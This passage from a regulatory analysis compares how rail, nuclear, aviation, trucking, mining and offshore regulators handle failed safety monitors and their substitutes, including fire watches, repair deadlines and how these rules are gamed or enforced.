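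The return to normal inspections is a useful model for other substitutes because it happens without a new decision by the regulator. But its trigger has a weakness, because the railroad proposes how to group its lines when it calculates the defect rates. One serious defect in 500 miles of testing gives a rate of 0.2 per 100 miles and brings back the extra inspections, while one in 2,000 miles gives 0.05 and does not. A railroad that chooses large groups also takes a risk, because a group that exceeds the limit loses the waiver on all its lines. Railroads can change the groups only once a year.

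The other weakness is that the trigger counts the defects that the instruments find. If a geometry car became less sensitive, its defect rate would fall and the railroad would appear to be doing better. Oconee's leak monitor had the same kind of silent failure. The regulator has other ways to catch it. Railroads must report whether the system was working during each inspection and disclose any they missed, and the regulator can run its own measurement vehicles over the same track. It can also pause the waiver if the equipment proves inadequate, even if the railroad has met every condition.

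The regulator's decision also forbids a railroad from temporarily lowering the speed limit on a stretch of track before a test, so that fewer conditions count as defects, and then raising it again without repairing anything.

The regulator granted the waiver without finding that the new arrangement was as safe as the old one. The association had claimed that the waiver would lead to earlier detection of defects, fewer injuries and greater efficiency, and the regulator replied that it needed data to confirm this. It granted the waiver partly to collect that data, and set it to expire after five years. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025) likewise presented the waiver as a way to expand field testing. Under the Mine Act's main test, an applicant could not have left open whether the new arrangement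 was as safe as the old one.

The union's president, Tony Cardwell, welcomed the limits but not the reduction, and argued that automated systems cannot replace the judgement of trained inspectors (*BMWED-IBT President Tony Cardwell Statement on Automated Track Inspection (ATI) Waiver Decision*, 2025). The union later announced that the railroad CSX had told the regulator it would use the waiver from 1 July 2026 (WSWS, *US railroad CSX plans to reduce human track inspections following government waiver*, 2026). In Congress, Titus proposed a statutory minimum of two visual inspections a week on main-line track at or above a certain speed class (*Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada*).

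### Norway's rule on impaired barriers

Norway's offshore petroleum regulations give the operating company more responsibility. They use the word "barrier" for the equipment, people and procedures that prevent an accident or limit its harm, so a gas detector is part of a barrier. The company must define what each barrier is for and how well it must perform. Its staff must know which barriers are impaired or not working, and the company must repair them or compensate for the loss.

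This duty applies to every barrier, so the company doesn't need a special licence condition to choose a substitute. It has to apply for an exemption only if it wants to depart from the regulations. The regulator, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, supervises how the company carries out the duty.

The standard of comparison also differs. Under NRC's 2005 summary, a licensee compares its proposal with the measure in its approved programme, typically a fire watch. A Norwegian operator has no such measure to match, so it has to work from the barrier's purpose and performance requirements. If a gas detector had to raise an alarm within a certain number of seconds, the operator would need to explain how its substitute makes up for losing that response. This keeps attention on the lost function, but it relies heavily on the operator having written good performance requirements before the equipment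 failed.

### The NRC's proposed changes

The NRC's tests may soon change. An executive order of May 2025 required the agency to complete a wholesale revision of its regulations within 18 months, according to the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*. That puts the deadline in November 2026. The NRC unveiled a proposal on 1 July 2026 and opened it to public comment until 31 August. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) summarises its main provisions.

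Nuclear News reports that the proposal would let licensees request alternatives to more of the requirements in 50.55a, and mentions no change to the two tests. Some licensees that now need an exemption could then apply for an alternative instead, without having to show special circumstances.

NRC also proposes to relax 10 CFR 50.59, which governs many of the other changes that licensees make to their plants without approval. One of its limits is that a change must not cause a "more than minimal increase" in certain risks. Licensees could use numerical risk results to show that they had met this limit. Those with an acceptable programme for checking their methods could also change some methods without the NRC review that is currently required. Both proposals would move decisions from the regulator to the licensee, and the quality of the licensee's risk calculations would matter more.

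The summary mentions no change to the fire licence condition, but the proposal could affect it indirectly. A licensee that changes its fire programme must still comply with the General Design Criteria, and the NRC proposes to allow deviations from those criteria without an exemption.

NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the proposal removes "unnecessary conservatism". Some of that conservatism is the margin that allows a degraded monitor or a weaker substitute to still be adequate. If NRC reduces the margin in the original requirements, a licensee may comply more easily while its equipment works but have more difficulty justifying a substitute when it fails.

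*Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reported that in September the NRC proposed another broad overhaul that would apply to existing plants as well as new applicants. Until the NRC issues final rules, licensees have to meet the current tests.

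## Applying substitutes written into the rules in advance

When approving some rules, the regulator also accepts the justification for continuing to operate if a monitor fails, perhaps decades before anyone needs it.

Most rules of this kind have four parts: a named fault, a substitute, a repair deadline, and a requirement to stop operating if the operator fails to provide the substitute or misses the deadline. Reactor technical specifications set these out in a table with columns for the condition, the required action and the completion time. Airlines use a list of equipment that is allowed to be out of order, with conditions beside each item. US rules for truck drivers' electronic logs and for fire sensors in coal mines follow this pattern less completely.

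The main advantage of writing substitutes in advance is that they are chosen before a monitor fails. After a failure, the people deciding whether to carry on usually lose money or miss a schedule if they stop. Rule writers don't know which plant will need the substitute or when, and they have time to consult specialists. The rule also applies to every operator with the same fault, so nobody gets a longer deadline by arguing more skilfully. The weakness is that rule writers have to guess what else will be happening when the monitor fails.

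### The leak monitor at Brunswick

While Brunswick's radioactivity monitor is out of service, technicians sample and analyse the containment air every 12 hours, and the licensee has 30 days to make the repair. If the licensee misses a sample or the 30 days run out, NRC requires operators to bring the reactor to hot shutdown (the chain reaction has stopped but the coolant is still hot) within 12 hours and to cold shutdown within 36 hours. The same deadlines apply if all the required leak detection systems are inoperable.

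The samples reveal a leak much more slowly than the air monitors do. NRC's explanatory notes to a revised standard specification for boiling water reactors, the type at Brunswick, describe the monitors as able to detect a leak of one gallon per minute within an hour, by which time 60 gallons have escaped. If the leak starts just after technicians have taken a sample, it can release 720 gallons before they take the next one, and the analysis takes more time. Waterford's licence allowed an even slower check when its flow switches failed, a calculation of the coolant inventory once every 24 hours.

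| How the leak is found | Longest wait | Water lost at one gallon per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Air monitor working as described | 1 hour | 60 gallons |
| Air sample (Brunswick) | 12 hours | 720 gallons |
| Inventory calculation (Waterford) | 24 hours | 1,440 gallons |

These are worst cases. A leak that starts at a random moment between two samples waits six hours on average, and loses 360 gallons.

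The plant can easily replace a gallon of water a minute, so the main danger is that the cracked pipe will break. The 12-hour interval is safe only if a crack leaking a gallon a minute would still be far from breaking the pipe 12 hours later. According to NRC's notes, the licence limits on leakage are well below the rates predicted for cracks of critical size, so operators should have time to shut down before a significant break. But the notes include no figure for how fast a crack might grow, and describe information every 12 hours only as "adequate to detect LEAKAGE".

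NRC also relies on the other monitors. In the standard specification, one measures the water that drains into a sump in the floor of the drywell, the chamber around the reactor, and another measures the water that condenses on the air coolers. Operators also determine the leak rate every eight hours. A leak would go unnoticed for 12 hours only if all of these missed it. The notes justify the 30 days on the grounds that at least one other form of detection remains available. They justify some other completion times by operating experience, whereas licensees can calculate certain others from the added risk.

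The time allowed depends on what still works:

| Lost | Still working | Substitute | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air monitors | Sump and cooler monitors | Air sample every 12 hours | 30 days |
| Sump monitor | Air and cooler monitors | No extra check | 30 days |
| Air and cooler monitors | Sump monitor | Air sample every 12 hours | 30 days to restore either |
| Sump and cooler monitors | Only the air monitor for radioactive gas | Air sample and a review of other signs of leakage every 12 hours | 7 days to restore either |
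| All | None | None | Immediate shutdown |

Two of these cases leave a single monitor, but the rules allow 30 days with only the sump monitor and 7 with only the gas monitor. Unlike the sump monitor, the gas monitor can't measure the size of a leak, and when the coolant contains little radioactivity it typically can't detect a leak of one gallon per minute within an hour. Operators who have only the gas monitor must also look for indirect signs of a leak, such as changes in the drywell's pressure, temperature and humidity.

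NRC acknowledges that the remaining equipment is not always equivalent. According to its notes, if the sump monitor fails, no form of sampling can provide the same information about the size of a leak. NRC still allows 30 days, so the justification is that the loss is tolerable for that long.

The working monitors do not always meet the one-hour standard either. The sump monitor may need more than an hour because water takes time to reach the sump, and NRC accepts this. Under the definition in these notes, an air monitor counts as operable if it could detect the leak within an hour at the level of coolant radioactivity its designers assumed, even if the coolant is now too clean for it to do so. Cleaner coolant was part of the problem at Oconee, but there the one-hour requirement was in the licensing basis. When the coolant is very clean, switching from the monitor to samples may therefore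 delay detection by less than the table indicates.

### Flight recorders

An airliner carries a cockpit voice recorder and a flight data recorder, which stores measurements such as speed and altitude. A failed recorder is the closest precedent for an AI agent's missing logs, because the aircraft flies just as well without it but investigators may be unable to explain a crash.

Airlines operate with broken equipment under a minimum equipment list. *Development and Use of an Operator’s MEL, NEF Program, and CDL* (FAA, 2023) explains that the FAA approves a master list for each type of aircraft, and the airline uses it to write its own list, which may be stricter but never more lenient. Each item has conditions and a repair category. Category B items must be repaired within 3 calendar days, category C within 10 and category D within 120, while category A items have their own limit written beside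 them. The day the fault is recorded does not count.

An approved list legally changes the aircraft's design, so the aircraft still complies with its certificate while a listed item is broken. The aircraft is no longer airworthy and may not take off if the airline violates one of the list's conditions, or if the broken item affects airworthiness and is not on the list.

The FAA lets an airline fly with one recorder broken if the other works, but the airline must repair the broken one within three flight-days. These terms are in two policy letters from August 2010. FAA's *Master Minimum Equipment List (MMEL)* (2026) for the Boeing 737, approved on 27 May 2026, still applies both.

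A flight-day is a calendar day on which the aircraft starts at least one flight. If an airline finds a fault on Monday and the aircraft is next scheduled to fly on Wednesday, Friday and Sunday, it can fly on all three days before the repair is due. Counting this way makes sense because a parked aircraft produces nothing to record. But a short-haul aircraft that makes six flights a day could make 18 flights without one of its recorders, while a long-haul aircraft might make only three.

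Strictly speaking, this rule provides no substitute, because the second recorder was already on board and does not start recording what the first no longer records. The FAA limits how many days the aircraft may fly with a failed recorder, and accepts that some evidence will be missing if it crashes during that time.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, objected to this in 1990. It can recommend changes to the FAA but cannot impose them. Its objection followed the crash of an Arrow Air DC-8 at Gander, Newfoundland, in December 1985, which killed all 256 people on board. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1990) reports that neither of the plane's recorders was working properly, and that the FAA at the time allowed airlines to fly for a short period with both out of order. Canadian investigators concluded that airlines should not be able to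 postpone recorder repairs at all.

By 1990, the FAA required one working recorder and a repair within three calendar days. The NTSB welcomed the first requirement but argued that one recorder could not replace the other. The two complement each other, and after a crash searchers may find only the one that was already broken. When a South African Airways 747 crashed into the Indian Ocean in 1987, searchers recovered the voice recorder from a depth of 14,500 feet but never located the data recorder. The voice recording corroborated other evidence of a fire in the cargo compartment. If the voice recorder had been out of order, investigators would have had no recording.

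The NTSB accepted that a broken recorder does not make an aircraft less airworthy, but it was concerned that missing evidence could cast doubt on every aircraft of the same type. In 1985 a China Airlines 747 fell out of control over the Pacific before its crew recovered, and the recorders showed that the aircraft was not at fault. Two other 747s crashed later that year. Without the China Airlines recordings, the NTSB argued, authorities might have had to consider grounding every 747. An assessment of the risk of a single flight can easily miss this consequence.

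The NTSB also called the three-day limit arbitrary. It wanted the FAA to consider the aircraft, its routes and the airline's repair facilities. The NTSB thought an Airbus A320, then a new type with computerized flight controls, should never depart with a broken data recorder. For other aircraft, it suggested that the airline could end the flight at the next destination where repairs were possible, and that the FAA could limit the number of take-offs and landings before the repair.

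In November 1991, the FAA replied that it would move recorders to category A, with a three-day limit that the airline could not extend. The NTSB accepted this, although the limit was no shorter than before.

Four years later, a case at Tower Air exposed a gap in the reply. On 5 December 1995, the airline recorded that six required measurements on one of its 747s were suspect. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1996) reports that the aircraft then flew a daily round trip between New York and Miami for three flight days. Tower Air's maintenance base was in New York, so the aircraft was at a suitable repair facility every day, but nobody attempted a repair until 7 December. The NTSB had understood the three-day allowance as time to reach a repair facility. It asked the FAA to allow flights only until an aircraft first reached one, with three days as the maximum.

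The repair on 7 December was also inadequate. Technicians replaced one unit and signed off all six measurements as repaired, although only one of the six passed through that unit. Under the maintenance manual, they should have tested each measurement separately, starting with its sensor, but the NTSB found no evidence that they had. On 20 December, the same aircraft had an accident during take-off from a snowy runway in New York, and 25 people were injured. The data on its recorder was scrambled and unusable.

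The scrambling came from a different unit, whose fault did not turn on the recorder's warning light in the cockpit. The unit also passed every bench test. An onboard self-test, which takes one technician less than two minutes, would have identified the fault, but the airline was required to run it only after replacing a component. The NTSB recommended running the self-test on every flight day.

A repair deadline doesn't help with a fault like this, because the time starts only when someone discovers the fault. The NTSB's 1990 letter describes a fault that lasted even longer, on a Galaxy Airlines Electra that crashed in Reno in 1985. Its recorder scratched data onto a roll of metal foil, and the aircraft had flown for 117 hours after the foil ran out. Many voice recorders of one model had also passed their self-tests while making poor recordings, so the NTSB wanted crews to listen briefly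 to the sound before each flight.

The FAA's *Flight Recorders and Cockpit Voice Recorders* (1992) gave more lenient terms to operators under the agency's general flying rules, which cover many private aircraft. They may fly for up to 15 days with either or both recorders out of order. The operator must record the date of failure in the maintenance records and place a notice where the pilot can see it. These steps show that a recorder isn't working, but they don't replace the lost recordings. The operator can have 15 more days if a pilot or an authorised repairer certifies that the repair needs the extra time. The FAA said it wanted to avoid grounding aircraft unnecessarily.

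### Truck drivers' electronic logs

The US limits the hours that truck and bus drivers may work, and most drivers must record their driving time with an electronic logging device connected to the engine. If the device malfunctions, a Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration rule, 49 CFR 395.34, lets the driver continue with paper records.

The driver must notify the company in writing within 24 hours and keep a paper log until the device works again. The driver must also reconstruct the records for the current day and the previous seven days, unless the driver already has them or can retrieve them from the device. The company must correct the malfunction within eight days of discovering it or hearing from the driver, whichever comes first. If the company needs longer, it must ask the regulator for an extension within five days of the driver's notice and explain what it has done to repair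 the device.

The flight recorder rule requires no such reconstruction because the records are used differently. Investigators need a flight recording only after something has gone wrong, but a roadside inspector needs the past week's hours to decide whether a driver may keep driving today. US limits apply to the total over seven or eight days, depending on the company's schedule, so one missing day can make the total meaningless. Today's record and those from the previous seven days cover the longer period.

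Reconstruction works here because the missing information is simple and other evidence of it often exists. A driver who has forgotten when Tuesday's shift ended may have a fuel receipt, a delivery note or a message to the dispatcher. Nobody could reconstruct the second-by-second position of an aircraft's controls this way.

The paper log is also weaker because it depends on what the driver writes down, while the electronic device takes driving time from the vehicle. A driver who has exceeded the limit has a reason to record fewer hours, and the company may too. Paper can therefore be an adequate substitute when the driver is honest, but it is a poor check against false records. An inspector can compare the log with receipts and delivery times, but this takes more work than reading the device.

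### Fire sensors in coal mines

Some underground coal mines use an atmospheric monitoring system, a network of sensors that report to an operator on the surface. Along conveyor belts, the sensors detect carbon monoxide or smoke from a fire. If they fail, 30 CFR 75.352 lets the belt keep running while technicians repair them, as long as trained people take over the monitoring.

The substitute depends on how much of the system has failed. If one sensor is out, a trained person must monitor continuously at that spot. If two or more neighbouring sensors are out, the mine can station someone at each or send people to patrol the whole affected area every hour. If the entire system is out, patrols must cover all the affected areas every hour.

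The rule also requires handheld detectors to detect gas or smoke at the same level as the sensors they replace. The people on watch must report their readings to the system's operator at least once an hour and must immediately report any reading at the alert or alarm level, unless they know the source is harmless. They must have a way to talk to the operator at points no more than 2,000 feet apart.

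A person standing at a failed sensor with an equally sensitive detector nearly replaces it. An hourly patrol with the same detector is weaker because it leaves the same gaps between checks as a fire watch at a nuclear plant, although moving air may carry the smoke to the patrol sooner. The rule requires the substitute to match the sensor's sensitivity, but not how often the sensor takes readings.

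Unlike the reactor and aviation rules, this rule sets no repair deadline in hours or days. It requires immediate action to restore the system and allows the belt to keep running only while people are present. The mine has to pay someone to stand by a failed sensor on every shift that the belt runs, which gives it a reason to repair the sensor quickly. An airline with a broken recorder has no comparable daily cost. Only the deadline pushes it to make the repair, and Tower Air waited until the deadline arrived.

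### How rules written in advance go wrong

Equipment lists usually cannot deal with simultaneous faults in unrelated systems, according to *Minimum Equipment List (MEL)*, an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary. The list may permit each fault by itself, but the aircraft's commander, who has a flight waiting to leave, has to decide whether to fly with all of them, using whatever guidance the airline provides.

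The standard reactor specification avoids some of this by listing combinations of failed leak monitors. Listing every combination is manageable for three monitors, which can fail in seven combinations. Ten monitors can fail in 1,023, so rule writers can list only those they consider likely or serious.

A hidden fault can also make staff choose the wrong line in the table. Before August 2004, Waterford's licence required three leak detection systems. As Murillo reports, the plant could run for up to 30 days with two, but with fewer it had to reach hot standby within six hours. When staff relied on the faulty flow switches while another system was out of service, they believed the plant could run for up to 30 days when it should have been shutting down.

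Operators can also use the grace period repeatedly. Suppose an aircraft's data recorder fails every Monday, and the airline repairs it each Thursday night after three more days of flying. The airline meets every deadline, but the aircraft flies without a working recorder for more than three days in every seven. Because a limit on each outage does not limit the total, the regulator could also cap the number of days out of service in a year, or treat a fault that soon returns as a continuation of the earlier one. Either method depends on honest repair records. At Tower Air, the log listed six measurements as repaired after a repair that could have fixed only one.

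The last problem is that a substitute can fail for the same reason as the monitor it replaces. Brunswick's air samples work well in place of a monitor with a broken pump or a dead circuit, because technicians take and measure them separately. But both methods depend on leaked coolant making the air radioactive. If the coolant has too little radioactivity for the monitor to detect a small leak, a sample may miss it too. The sump monitor would be more useful in that case, because it responds to the water itself.

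The same thing could happen in a mine that calibrates its fixed sensors and portable detectors from one cylinder of test gas. If the cylinder holds less carbon monoxide than its label states, all the instruments will read too high and may raise false alarms, and if it holds more, they will read too low and may miss a fire. A patrol carrying one of those detectors would still satisfy a rule that requires only equal rated sensitivity, so the mine should check the detector against gas from a different source before relying on it.

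## Choosing a substitute for a fault the rules did not foresee

A plant's approved fire programme leaves out some faults, and for others it prescribes a substitute that doesn't suit the room. According to the NRC, most of the prescribed measures have hardly changed since the years after the Browns Ferry fire, when they were written for common faults such as blocked sprinkler heads and damaged fire doors. For an unusual fault, the agency expects the licensee to devise a measure for that case and have a qualified fire protection engineer assess it. A licensee with the standard fire licence condition can then adopt the measure through the written evaluation described in Regulatory Issue Summary 2005-07.

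### Matching the lost layer of protection

Most substitutes do one of three jobs, and each leaves something undone:

| Job | Examples | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a fire another way | Patrol, wireless smoke detector, camera | The fire still has to be put out |
| Make a fire less likely | Ban on welding, removal of combustible material | A fire that starts anyway may burn unnoticed |
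| Limit the harm | Extra hoses, temporary fire barrier, operators briefed on how to shut down | A fire may still start and go unseen |

The NRC bases the choice on how well a measure offsets the loss of defence in depth. The licensee must identify which layer the fault has weakened and look first for a measure that restores it. Strengthening another layer can also work, but the licensee must explain why it makes up for the loss. A ban on welding, for example, strengthens fire prevention but does not prevent a fire that starts inside an electrical cabinet.

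Two smoke detectors of the same model can need different substitutes. If a detector only sounds an alarm, a person or a second detector can give the warning instead. If it also triggers the sprinklers, its failure disables them too, and a person who raises the alarm can't replace them. The NRC therefore considers such detectors more critical. When sprinklers fail in an area with both trains of shutdown equipment, all seven plants in its sample require a continuous fire watch with backup fire-fighting equipment, but they require only an hourly patrol in areas without both trains.

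The NRC illustrates the method with an invented fault. A room contains mostly train A equipment, but cables for train B also pass through it, in a tray wrapped in material rated to resist fire for three hours. Operators would need train B if a serious fire broke out there. Staff find cracks in the underside of the wrapping large enough to see the cables through. The tray runs close to electrical cabinets and outside the sprinklers' coverage. A short circuit between two wires in one of the cables would close a valve, cutting off water to a pump and destroying it.

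The fire programme requires an hourly patrol for a damaged barrier. NRC estimates that a fire in the cabinets would damage the cable in 5 to 8 minutes, while the fire brigade takes 10 minutes on average to reach the room. An hourly patrol has only an 8 to 13 percent chance of arriving before the damage, and whoever is on patrol would still have to put the fire out. The room's smoke detectors are also working, so the patrol mostly duplicates them.

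The NRC rates the degradation of each layer as low, moderate or high. In this room, prevention is normal and the detectors work, but the brigade would probably arrive too late to save the cable. The protection of shutdown equipment is highly degraded because the wrapping is cracked and operators have no procedure for saving the pump. A patrol would not strengthen this layer.

The NRC suggests wrapping the damaged section in a ceramic fibre blanket or installing a detector that can sense a fire before it produces flames. Either way, operators would get instructions for protecting the pump. The blanket is the closer match because it works even if nobody arrives in time, while the detector gains time only if the fire smoulders first.

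The licensee also has to check a substitute for side effects. Cables wrapped in a blanket lose heat less easily and can carry less current, and the blanket's weight could matter in an earthquake, so NRC expects calculations for both. NRC also warns that closing a valve to isolate a leak may change the flow to other equipment and make the operators' work harder. Instructions for operators can also make their work harder, since someone who is busy saving a pump can't do another job. In its operability guidance, the agency asks for substitutes that are fairly simple and have little effect on operators.

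Sometimes the licensee can restore the original system for part of the day. In another of NRC's hypothetical cases, workers spend six weeks running new cables through the wall of a room that has an automatic carbon dioxide fire suppression system. The gas could suffocate the workers and would leak out through the new holes, so the licensee locks the system out and posts a continuous fire watch.

But the crew works only one eight-hour shift a day. At the end of each shift, the workers could plug the holes with intumescent pillows, fire-resistant cushions that swell when heated, and the licensee could turn the carbon dioxide system back on for the remaining 16 hours. This adds a daily routine that has to work every time. Someone must confirm that the room is empty and the holes are sealed before turning the system on, and lock it out again before the crew returns.

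### What a fire watch can and cannot do

The hourly fire watch is the most widely used substitute in US nuclear fire protection. NRC distinguishes three kinds of watch:

- A continuous fire watch stays in one fire area, a part of the plant enclosed by fire barriers. If equipment blocks the view, the person walks around the area.
- An hourly fire watch visits each assigned place 24 times in 24 hours, at 60-minute intervals. One person can cover several fire areas if the whole round fits within the hour.
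- A roving fire watch tours its areas once every eight hours. Fire programmes don't typically include it, but NRC has approved it in special circumstances, such as for faults inside containment.

An hourly visit may be up to 15 minutes late. This margin is for occasional delays, and the licensee may not use it repeatedly to reduce the number of patrols. If every interval lasted 75 minutes, the watch would complete only 19 visits in 24 hours.

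An hourly patrol is usually acceptable if the area has working fixed detectors, but an area with no automatic detection typically needs someone there all the time. The choice therefore usually depends on whether the failed detector was one of several or the only one.

Fire watches learn to recognise combustible materials and ignition sources, report fires and keep accurate records. If their duties include fighting fires, their training should include putting out a practice fire with the equipment they will carry. A person on continuous watch can't have other duties that would require leaving the post, and normally stays until operations staff relieve them.

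A person on watch can notice hazards that a detector would miss and can close a door to keep a fire from spreading. In October 2009, NRC inspectors at one plant saw sparks from a grinder fly four to five feet with no fire watch posted. The plant had stopped requiring a fire watch for this type of grinding in 2003. The inspectors objected partly because a fire watch could have reported a fire and closed doors.

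These advantages depend on the person staying alert. NRC lists alertness among a fire watch's duties but gives no measured rate of missed fires. Laboratory experiments since the 1940s have generally found that people watching for a rare signal miss it more often as time passes, and that much of this change happens in the first half-hour. Many of these experiments used dials or screens, so they apply most directly to someone watching a camera picture. A patrol may do better because walking is more varied and smoke gets easier to notice as a fire grows.

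A licensee that posts a continuous watch should therefore not assume that the people on watch are always attentive. It could shorten their shifts, or release harmless test smoke without warning and record how long they take to report it. Patrol records would show only that someone was there.

Assigning a fire watch does not guarantee that someone attends it. NRC (1996) judged the fire protection programme at Waterford generally effective, but its inspector found several deficiencies in how fire watches performed and opened a violation for failure to follow fire watch procedures.

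### Replacing the watch with cameras

In the NRC's third example, a sprinkler system fails its pressure test in a large, high-ceilinged room with high radiation. The sprinklers protect cables that operators would need to shut down the reactor, and the cables also have a fire-resistant wrapping rated for one hour. The fire programme requires a continuous fire watch, but the person keeping watch would receive a high radiation dose. Equipment also blocks the view of some cables, which could make a fire hard to locate.

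Some plants have put ordinary security cameras in such rooms and let an hourly fire watch check the picture from a safer place. Video image detection can use the same cameras, but software analyses the picture for smoke or flames, using changes in brightness, contrast, edges, movement and colour, and raises the alarm.

| Measure | When it checks the room | Main gain | Main loss |
|---|---|---|---|
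| Person in the room | Continuously | Can smell smoke, notice hazards and act at once | High radiation dose |
| Ordinary cameras with an hourly watch | Once an hour | Much lower dose | A fire can go unseen for most of an hour |
| Video image detection | Continuously | Much lower dose and an automatic alarm | Depends on light, a clear view and reliable software |

Ordinary cameras reduce the dose but leave the same long gaps between checks as an hourly patrol. Video image detection removes the gaps. It could also be faster than a conventional detector under a high ceiling, because the smoke only has to appear in the picture, not reach the detector. The system can store video too, which would give investigators much better evidence than a patrol sheet.

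The NRC concludes that video image detection would probably be a suitable alternative to the continuous watch in this room, but the argument has gaps. Equipment that blocks a person's view can also block a camera's, and a person can move to see around it. Fixed cameras can't, so the licensee might need many of them.

The loss of the room's sprinklers is the more serious gap, because a camera can't put out a fire. A fire watch can't fully replace sprinklers either, and the plants in NRC's sample add backup fire-fighting equipment. NRC says the one-hour wrapping would not be enough to protect the cable without the sprinklers. Yet it rates the degradation of that layer as low, which is hard to reconcile with its reasoning.

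Someone reviewing this proposal should check at least the following:

- **View.** The cameras should cover every place where a fire could start or reach the cables, including the tops of the cabinets.
- **Light.** Most of these systems do not work in the dark, so the reviewer should ask what happens if the room loses its lighting.
- **False alarms.** Steam can resemble smoke. Some systems let staff exclude parts of the picture or require a sign of fire to persist before the alarm sounds. An excluded patch must not hide a cabinet, and the delay must not use up the time needed to save the cable.
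- **Picture quality.** Dirt on the lens or a change in focus can weaken detection, so the system should be able to recognise a poor picture and report it.
- **Response.** The licensee should show who receives the alarm, how quickly the brigade can enter a room with high radiation, and what equipment it will have.
- **Lost duties.** Someone still has to look for stray combustible material. The camera also has to be installed, and for a short outage the dose to technicians could cancel much of the benefit.

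The US fire alarm code has recognised video image detection since 2007, but it requires an engineering evaluation for each use. Good results in one room are therefore weak evidence that the system will work in another with different lighting and obstructions.

Another plant used a detection system that sent its alarm to the control room over telephone lines, and a fire watch checked that the lines were working. Assigning a person to this check was sensible because a dead line would have seemed the same to the control room as no fire.

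### Fire watches used for the wrong fault

In 1996 NRC inspectors found that the Palisades plant was relying on hourly patrols alone to compensate for several design flaws that could have made it harder for operators to shut the reactor down safely after a fire. The licensee had neither warned the operators about the flaws nor given them an interim plan while engineers considered permanent corrections. After a fire in one of the affected areas, operators would have had to diagnose the damage and make many repairs before they could reach and maintain a safe shutdown.

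In its enforcement notice, the NRC proposed a $50,000 penalty. The agency took the licensee's reliance on patrols as evidence that it had not acted as urgently as the flaws required. A patrol might have found a fire earlier, but it would not have helped operators determine which valve to open once the cables had burned.

In July 1997 NRC issued Information Notice 97-48 to warn licensees about inadequate or inappropriate substitutes found at several plants. According to NRC's summary, a fire watch alone is the wrong substitute if a safe-shutdown function lacks adequate protection from fire. Where fire could damage control circuits, manual actions by operators may be more effective, if the licensee can show that they are feasible and reliable. However, NRC's *Information Notices Related to Fire Protection* states that such notices impose no new requirements and require no specific action.

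The problem came up again in 2010 over fires that could damage several circuits and make valves or pumps operate by themselves. Industry representatives told the NRC that they were using operators' existing rounds, made once per shift, as a general substitute. A shift lasts 8 or 12 hours, so the rounds were far less frequent than an hourly patrol. NRC staff replied that rounds alone were not appropriate and that the fault was equivalent to a missing fire barrier.

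Operators would have made these rounds anyway, so calling them a substitute gave the plant no extra protection. NRC inspectors accepted operator rounds at Millstone that same year, but the licensee had added checks that the fire detection system was working.

Another licensee had made a similar mistake by 2002. It changed its programme so that it could take sprinklers or fire barriers out of service without posting a fire watch, arguing that a watch added little where automatic detectors worked. NRC inspectors found no technical basis for this. The plant's normal protection already included the detectors as well as the sprinklers, so the detectors couldn't make up for losing the sprinklers.

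### The redefined watch and the petition for binding rules

In November 1995, NRC inspectors at Waterford found that the plant had redefined "continuous fire watch". The procedure had kept the person on watch in a single fire area, but the new version let one person patrol several areas and pass through each every 15 to 20 minutes.

Waterford's licensee based the change on a letter the agency had sent to another licensee. But that letter allowed one person to cover several zones within a single fire area, so somebody would always be in the area. In August 1998, nearly three years after the inspection, NRC headquarters staff rejected the new definition. They concluded that the licensee had not justified the change technically or shown that the new watch was equivalent to the old one.

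The NRC lets a continuous watch check each room of a single fire area about every 15 minutes, with a five-minute margin, as long as the rooms are easy to reach and see and nobody is welding, grinding or burning there. The decision depends on the person staying inside the same fire barriers, as well as on the interval. Someone in the next room may smell smoke or hear a cabinet burning, which is less likely from another fire area because the walls and doors in between are built to contain a fire.

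Waterford's change later became an example in a petition for binding rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists and Beyond Nuclear, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, submitted the petition to the agency on 1 May 2017. They wanted a rule defining which substitutes licensees may use, when they must use them and for how long.

According to *Fire Protection Compensatory Measures*, the NRC's decision on the petition, the petitioners argued that guidance on substitutes is unenforceable and unclear, and that the public had no proper chance to influence it. Lochbaum (2017) wrote in *Ad Hoc Fire Protection at Nuclear Plants Not Good Enough* that a dozen reactors were using substitutes instead of complying with the fire regulations. He also claimed that the agency could not punish Waterford's owner for redefining the fire watch because no requirements covered such measures.

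The inspection record gives that claim some support. NRC opened a violation over Waterford's fire watch procedures, but it recorded the new definition separately, as an item for follow-up. The Palisades penalty shows the agency could act when a licensee relied on poor substitutes, although that case also involved serious design flaws.

Pitesa (2017) opposed the proposal in *Comments on Petition for Rulemaking*, written on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. The agency received seven submissions in all. Some supported the petition without giving reasons, and others argued that the existing licence conditions were already clear and enforceable.

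The NRC denied the petition on 2 April 2020, saying it lacked enough new information or argument to justify a rule. The agency agreed that its guidance documents are not enforceable, but pointed out that each plant's approved fire programme contains its substitute measures and that the licence requires the plant to follow the programme. A licensee that fails to implement these measures properly therefore violates its licence.

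On clarity, the agency said that each approved programme explicitly states the required measures. On openness, it cited the 2009 edition of its main fire protection guide, for which it had answered 97 public comments. It had not asked for comments on Regulatory Issue Summary 2005-07 because it considered that document informational.

The answer on enforcement is convincing for a licensee that skips a patrol, but less so for Waterford, where the licensee kept the name of the measure and changed what it meant. The standard licence condition lets a licensee make such a change without prior approval. If an inspector objects, headquarters can take years to give a definite answer, as it did at Waterford.

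A binding definition of "continuous fire watch" could have prevented that dispute, but a binding list of substitutes would be riskier because it could encourage licensees to post a fire watch where a blanket around a cable would do more good. The petitioners asked for one rule that set out both the permitted measures and their conditions, so the agency would have had to write conditions that left room for unusual faults.

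## Testing whether the substitute measures as well as the original

The US rule on emissions monitors sets out how to show that a substitute is equivalent to the original, so an owner can work out whether a substitute will pass before applying. Waterford's licensee had not shown this equivalence for its redefined fire watch.

Part 75 of the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA's) air regulations, first published in 1993, requires many power stations that burn coal, oil or gas to measure their emissions continuously. A plant's owner must hold one allowance for each ton of sulfur dioxide the plant emits, and companies can buy and sell these allowances. A monitor that reads low therefore saves the owner money.

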